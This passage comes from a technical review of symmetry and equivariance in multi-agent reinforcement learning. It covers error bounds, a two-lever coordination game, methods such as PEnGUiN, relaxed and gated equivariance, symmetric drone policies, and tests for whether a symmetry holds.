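$$\sum_{\text{orbits } O}\; \min_{y} \sum_{x \in O,\; f(x) \neq y} p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ and $y$ ranges over the labels. If two mirror-image situations have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and need different labels, the network errs at least 30% of the time.

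When the output is a number or a vector, the network's best compromise is to average the right responses. For the usual transformations, such as rotations and reflections, its mean squared error on each orbit is at least the variance of those responses after undoing the transformation. If the drone needs a thrust of 1.2 into the wind and 0.8 with it, equally often, the network does best by always choosing 1.0, and its mean squared error is 0.04.

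Wang and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot arm with two kinds of task. Stacking a triangle on a cube works the same way in a mirror, but sorting does not, because the arm must push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks are stacking, a mirror-equivariant policy can succeed at most $0.5 + 0.5c$ of the time. The trained policy came close to that limit at every mixture they tried, while an ordinary network's success rate hardly changed with the mixture.

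Extrinsic equivariance sets no such limit, and earlier work found that it can improve learning, but it can also make an easy problem hard. In another version of the sorting job, the two sides of the table had different grey shades, so a mirrored scene never matched a real one. The equivariant policy could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

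### Two nearly equal levers

These bounds apply to a single network with a known right answer. In a team, a tiny asymmetry can matter far more, because it may be the only thing the agents can use to coordinate.

Suppose two strangers each pull one of two levers. They earn 1 if both pull the first, 1.01 if both pull the second, and nothing if they differ. A designer might reasonably call the levers equivalent. Each agent must then toss a coin, and the expected reward is

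$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1.01 \approx 0.50.$$

Agents that use the difference both pull the second lever and earn 1.01. Ignoring this 1% difference halves the reward. A single agent that tossed a coin to choose between prizes of 1 and 1.01 would lose only 0.005 on average.

Training without the symmetry constraint doesn't guarantee the 1.01 payoff. If both agents start with more than about a 50.25% chance of pulling the first lever, each earns more on average by pulling that lever, and training can make them settle on it. Separate runs could still split almost evenly between the levers.

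Both agents must also detect the difference to use it. Suppose each agent estimates the two payoffs separately, with independent, normally distributed errors, and pulls the lever that looks better.

| Standard deviation of each error | Chance that the agents match | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | over 99.9% | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | 86% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 51% | 0.51 |

Once the errors are several times larger than the difference, agents that reason carefully about which lever is better earn hardly more than they would by tossing a coin. More data helps. If single payouts vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging 625 pulls of each lever reduces the error to 0.002, but both designers have to collect that much. The agents need matching estimates rather than accurate ones, since two agents that shared the same wrong estimate would still earn 1.

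If we add a third lever that pays 0.9 for a match, then with errors of 0.005, agents that treat the top two levers as equivalent both pull the third and earn 0.9, while agents that try to pick the best lever earn 0.86. A false symmetry can therefore be a good assumption when the difference it hides is too small for both agents to detect reliably. The cat/dog variant, with its 0.01 bonus for switching on the light, was a similar case and helped motivate learning return-preserving symmetries.

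### Where asymmetry comes from, and how it spreads

McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025), in *PEnGUiN*, sort the common causes by how they break a symmetry.

| Kind | What still holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | Every transformation, with a small error | Gusts of wind, faulty sensors |
| Subgroup | Only some of the transformations | Gravity: a drone can turn about the vertical axis but not tip over |
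| Feature-wise | The symmetry of some inputs but not others | An obstacle that stays put when everything else rotates |
| Regional | The symmetry outside a certain area | A zone that agents must avoid |

Symmetry can also fail because the agents differ. *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small variations in power supply or build make nominally identical robots unequal, so exchanging them is no longer an exact symmetry. The heterogeneity measures described earlier can estimate how unequal they are. For very large groups, *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2025) replaces a game between unequal agents with a symmetric game and solves that. It proves that the solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error that depends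 on how unequal the agents are. However, a Nash equilibrium can still be a poor result for the team, as in the taxi example.

In a task with many steps, a local asymmetry has distant effects. The value of a situation depends on the situations that follow it, so an error about one obstacle also distorts the values of the places that lead to it. Park, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the effect. Suppose that transforming a state and action changes the reward by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the distribution of next states by at most $\epsilon_P$. Then the optimal action values satisfy

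$$|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(gs,ga)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma\, c\, \epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $c$ reflects how much the optimal values vary between states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward difference of 0.01 at every step can add up to a difference of 1 in value.

Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for teams and conclude that symmetry stays useful when it is only partly true. The two-lever game shows that the bound doesn't guarantee this for agents that act separately. The values of the two matching pairs differ by 0.01, and because the game has one step, the bound is also 0.01. But forcing the agents to treat the levers alike lowers their expected payoff by 0.51. The bound misses this loss because it compares joint actions, as if a central controller chose for both agents. A controller could toss one coin for both and get 1.005 on average.

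Yu and colleagues tested van der Pol and colleagues' equivariant message-passing network after breaking the symmetry of its task with three levels of noise. The network's performance fell as the noise increased.

### Blending constrained and unconstrained computation

PEnGUiN is a graph network that can be equivariant in some places and not in others. It extends E2GN2, the equivariant network from the previous section. Each agent receives two messages from every other agent or object. The first, $m_{ij}$, depends on the distance between them, which a rotation doesn't change. The second, $n_{ij}$, depends on their actual coordinates, so it can carry information such as "we are in the north-east corner". The network mixes the two:

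$$m_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij} + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}.$$

It then computes the agent's new coordinates twice, once with E2GN2's equivariant rule ($u_i^{\text{eq}}$) and once without any constraint ($u_i^{\text{free}}$), and mixes the results in the same proportion:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, u_i^{\text{eq}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_i^{\text{free}}.$$

The layer is the same as an E2GN2 layer when the *symmetry score* $\alpha$ is 1, and an ordinary graph network layer when $\alpha$ is 0. A small extra network learns to set $\alpha$ from each agent's or object's position and type, so the score can be high in open space and low near a hazard.

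McClellan and colleagues tested three ways of breaking the symmetry, using the Spread task from the previous section and Tag, where a team chases a faster evader. In the first, a sensor bias shifted the observed positions of landmarks and the evader by 0.3 to one side. In the second, agents lost 5 points in Spread and 15 in Tag for entering the upper-right quarter of the map. In the third, a decoy looked like the agents' target but earned nothing.

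The fully equivariant networks did well without these changes, but the sensor bias and the penalized region hurt their performance badly. The ordinary graph network's performance dropped less, but it never reached PEnGUiN's best scores in the asymmetric versions. PEnGUiN did well in all of them. It also learned faster than the other networks on a simulated racetrack and roundabout, where the edges of the road break the symmetry. These experiments varied the kind of asymmetry but not its strength, so they don't show how much asymmetry it takes before exact equivariance stops helping.

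In the costly-region version of Tag, the learned score $\alpha$ was lower in the upper-right quarter, where the symmetry fails, than elsewhere. Setting $\alpha$ by hand to 0 inside the region and 1 outside made learning faster still, so a designer who knows where a symmetry fails should set $\alpha$ directly.

PEnGUiN gives up the guarantee that comes with exact symmetry. Even in the fully symmetric version of Tag, $\alpha$ rose quickly but did not reach 1. This may matter little for agents that trained together, the only case McClellan and colleagues tested. It could matter more for agents that trained separately, since small remaining preferences can support private conventions, as in Hanabi.

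### Relaxing the symmetry, or switching it off locally

Park and colleagues relax the constraint throughout the network. Their layers attach an adjustable weight to each transformation in the group. Equal weights give exact equivariance, and training can make them unequal if that fits the data better. The table shows the total reward of the best policy each method learned from camera images on three simulated control tasks.

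| Task | Relaxed symmetry | Exact symmetry | No symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 389 | 522 | 309 |
| Acrobot, tilted gravity | 471 | 382 | 358 |
| Cartpole | 876 | 881 | 881 |
| Cartpole, actions repeated in one region | 859 | 749 | 855 |
| Reacher | 903 | 950 | 519 |
| Reacher, actions reversed in one region | 757 | 707 | 243 |

Relaxed symmetry did best in all three altered tasks, although its lead in Reacher is within the margin of error and its lead over the ordinary network in Cartpole is tiny. Park and colleagues say that relaxing the symmetry doesn't hurt performance when the symmetry is exact, but the results on the original Acrobot contradict this. The altered Reacher gives a reason not to drop a symmetry too quickly, since the exactly symmetric network still scored almost three times as high as the ordinary one. The symmetric network may have learned to detect from successive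 images where its actions were reversed.

In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) drop the symmetry assumption only where it fails. Their single-agent method trains two models to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where their predictions differ unusually strongly, the symmetry is probably broken, and a gate switches from an equivariant decision network to an ordinary one.

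They also measured the effect of increasing asymmetry by adding obstacles to a grid. The agent couldn't observe these obstacles directly. With no obstacles, the gated agent matched a strictly equivariant one. With more obstacles, the strictly equivariant agent deteriorated much faster than the others, while the gated agent kept performing well. On a robot arm with realistic joint limits and collisions, the agents with strict and relaxed equivariance both became unstable or collapsed. In a swimming task with nearly exact symmetry, both finished slightly ahead of the gated agent.

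The gate can miss an asymmetry that only matters later. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a left or a right corridor, and the right one is blocked at the far end. The first step into either corridor works the same way, so the two predictors agree and the gate selects the equivariant network. That network must assign both first steps the same value, although only one leads to the goal. The good results suggest that such errors were tolerable in these tasks. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that where the asymmetry is everywhere, as with gravity, the gate mostly selects the ordinary network, and the method offers little benefit.

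### Adding symmetry to drones that lack it

Because of gravity, the dynamics of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, aren't symmetric under all rotations in space. But its goals can be, since reaching a formation and avoiding collisions are worth the same however the scene is rotated. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bousias, Pertigkiozoglou et al., 2025) uses this symmetry by splitting the policy in two. An equivariant network processes the positions and motions of nearby drones, and an ordinary network turns its output into motor commands that can depend on which way is down.

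They prove that, for a broad class of machines, some optimal policy has this form if the reward is symmetric. The proof uses an imaginary machine with extra controls that make its dynamics symmetric, then translates its commands into ones the real machine can carry out. Nobody has to build or describe the imaginary machine, because the translation is learned in training. But because it is learned, training is not guaranteed to find the split in the proof.

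In simulation with eight drones, the best symmetric policy averaged a collision rate of 2.5% over eight scenarios, compared with about 7% to 17% for four standard methods. Adding symmetry to a method called K-Attention, with nothing else changed, cut collisions from about 17% to 4%. Bousias and colleagues suggest that collisions are rare in training, so a network that can reuse each one in every orientation learns more from them. The policies also flew 128 drones in the same room without further training. Collision rates rose to about 16% for the symmetric policies and to between 35% and 46% for the others.

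### Testing a symmetry before imposing it

The most direct test is to try the transformation. Yu and colleagues take a recorded step, in which action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. They then put the simulator in the transformed state $gs$, apply the transformed action $ga$, and see where it leads. If the symmetry holds, the new state $\bar{s}'$ equals $gs'$. They score the match as

$$D = 1 - \frac12\, \frac{\lVert gs' - \bar{s}' \rVert^2}{\lVert gs' \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar{s}' \rVert^2},$$

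which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two states are exact opposites. A designer sets a threshold below which the method ignores the symmetry. Above it, $D$ determines how strongly training relies on the symmetry at first, and this reliance fades as training goes on.

The score can be misleading if the coordinates are large. Suppose an agent at position 10 should move to 11, but wind pushes it back to 9. It moves in the opposite direction to the one the symmetry predicts, yet $D$ is 0.99. Scoring the change in position instead, with a predicted $+1$ and an actual $-1$, gives 0. The score also leaves out rewards, so it would not detect the difference between the two levers. Designers should compare rewards separately.

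This test needs a simulator that can start from any state. Designers who have only recorded data can instead check how much Chang and colleagues' two predictors disagree, or train a relaxed network and inspect its weights. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) proves that weights that start equal diverge during training to match the data's actual symmetry. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the weights generally differed or varied more in the altered tasks than in the originals.

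Another check for a team is to relabel the whole joint policy and compare its return with the original's. A difference larger than the sampling error shows that the relabelling isn't an exact symmetry. Equal returns are less conclusive, because the team may never reach the situations where the symmetry fails. Repeating the check with several different policies, including some that explore widely, makes it more informative.
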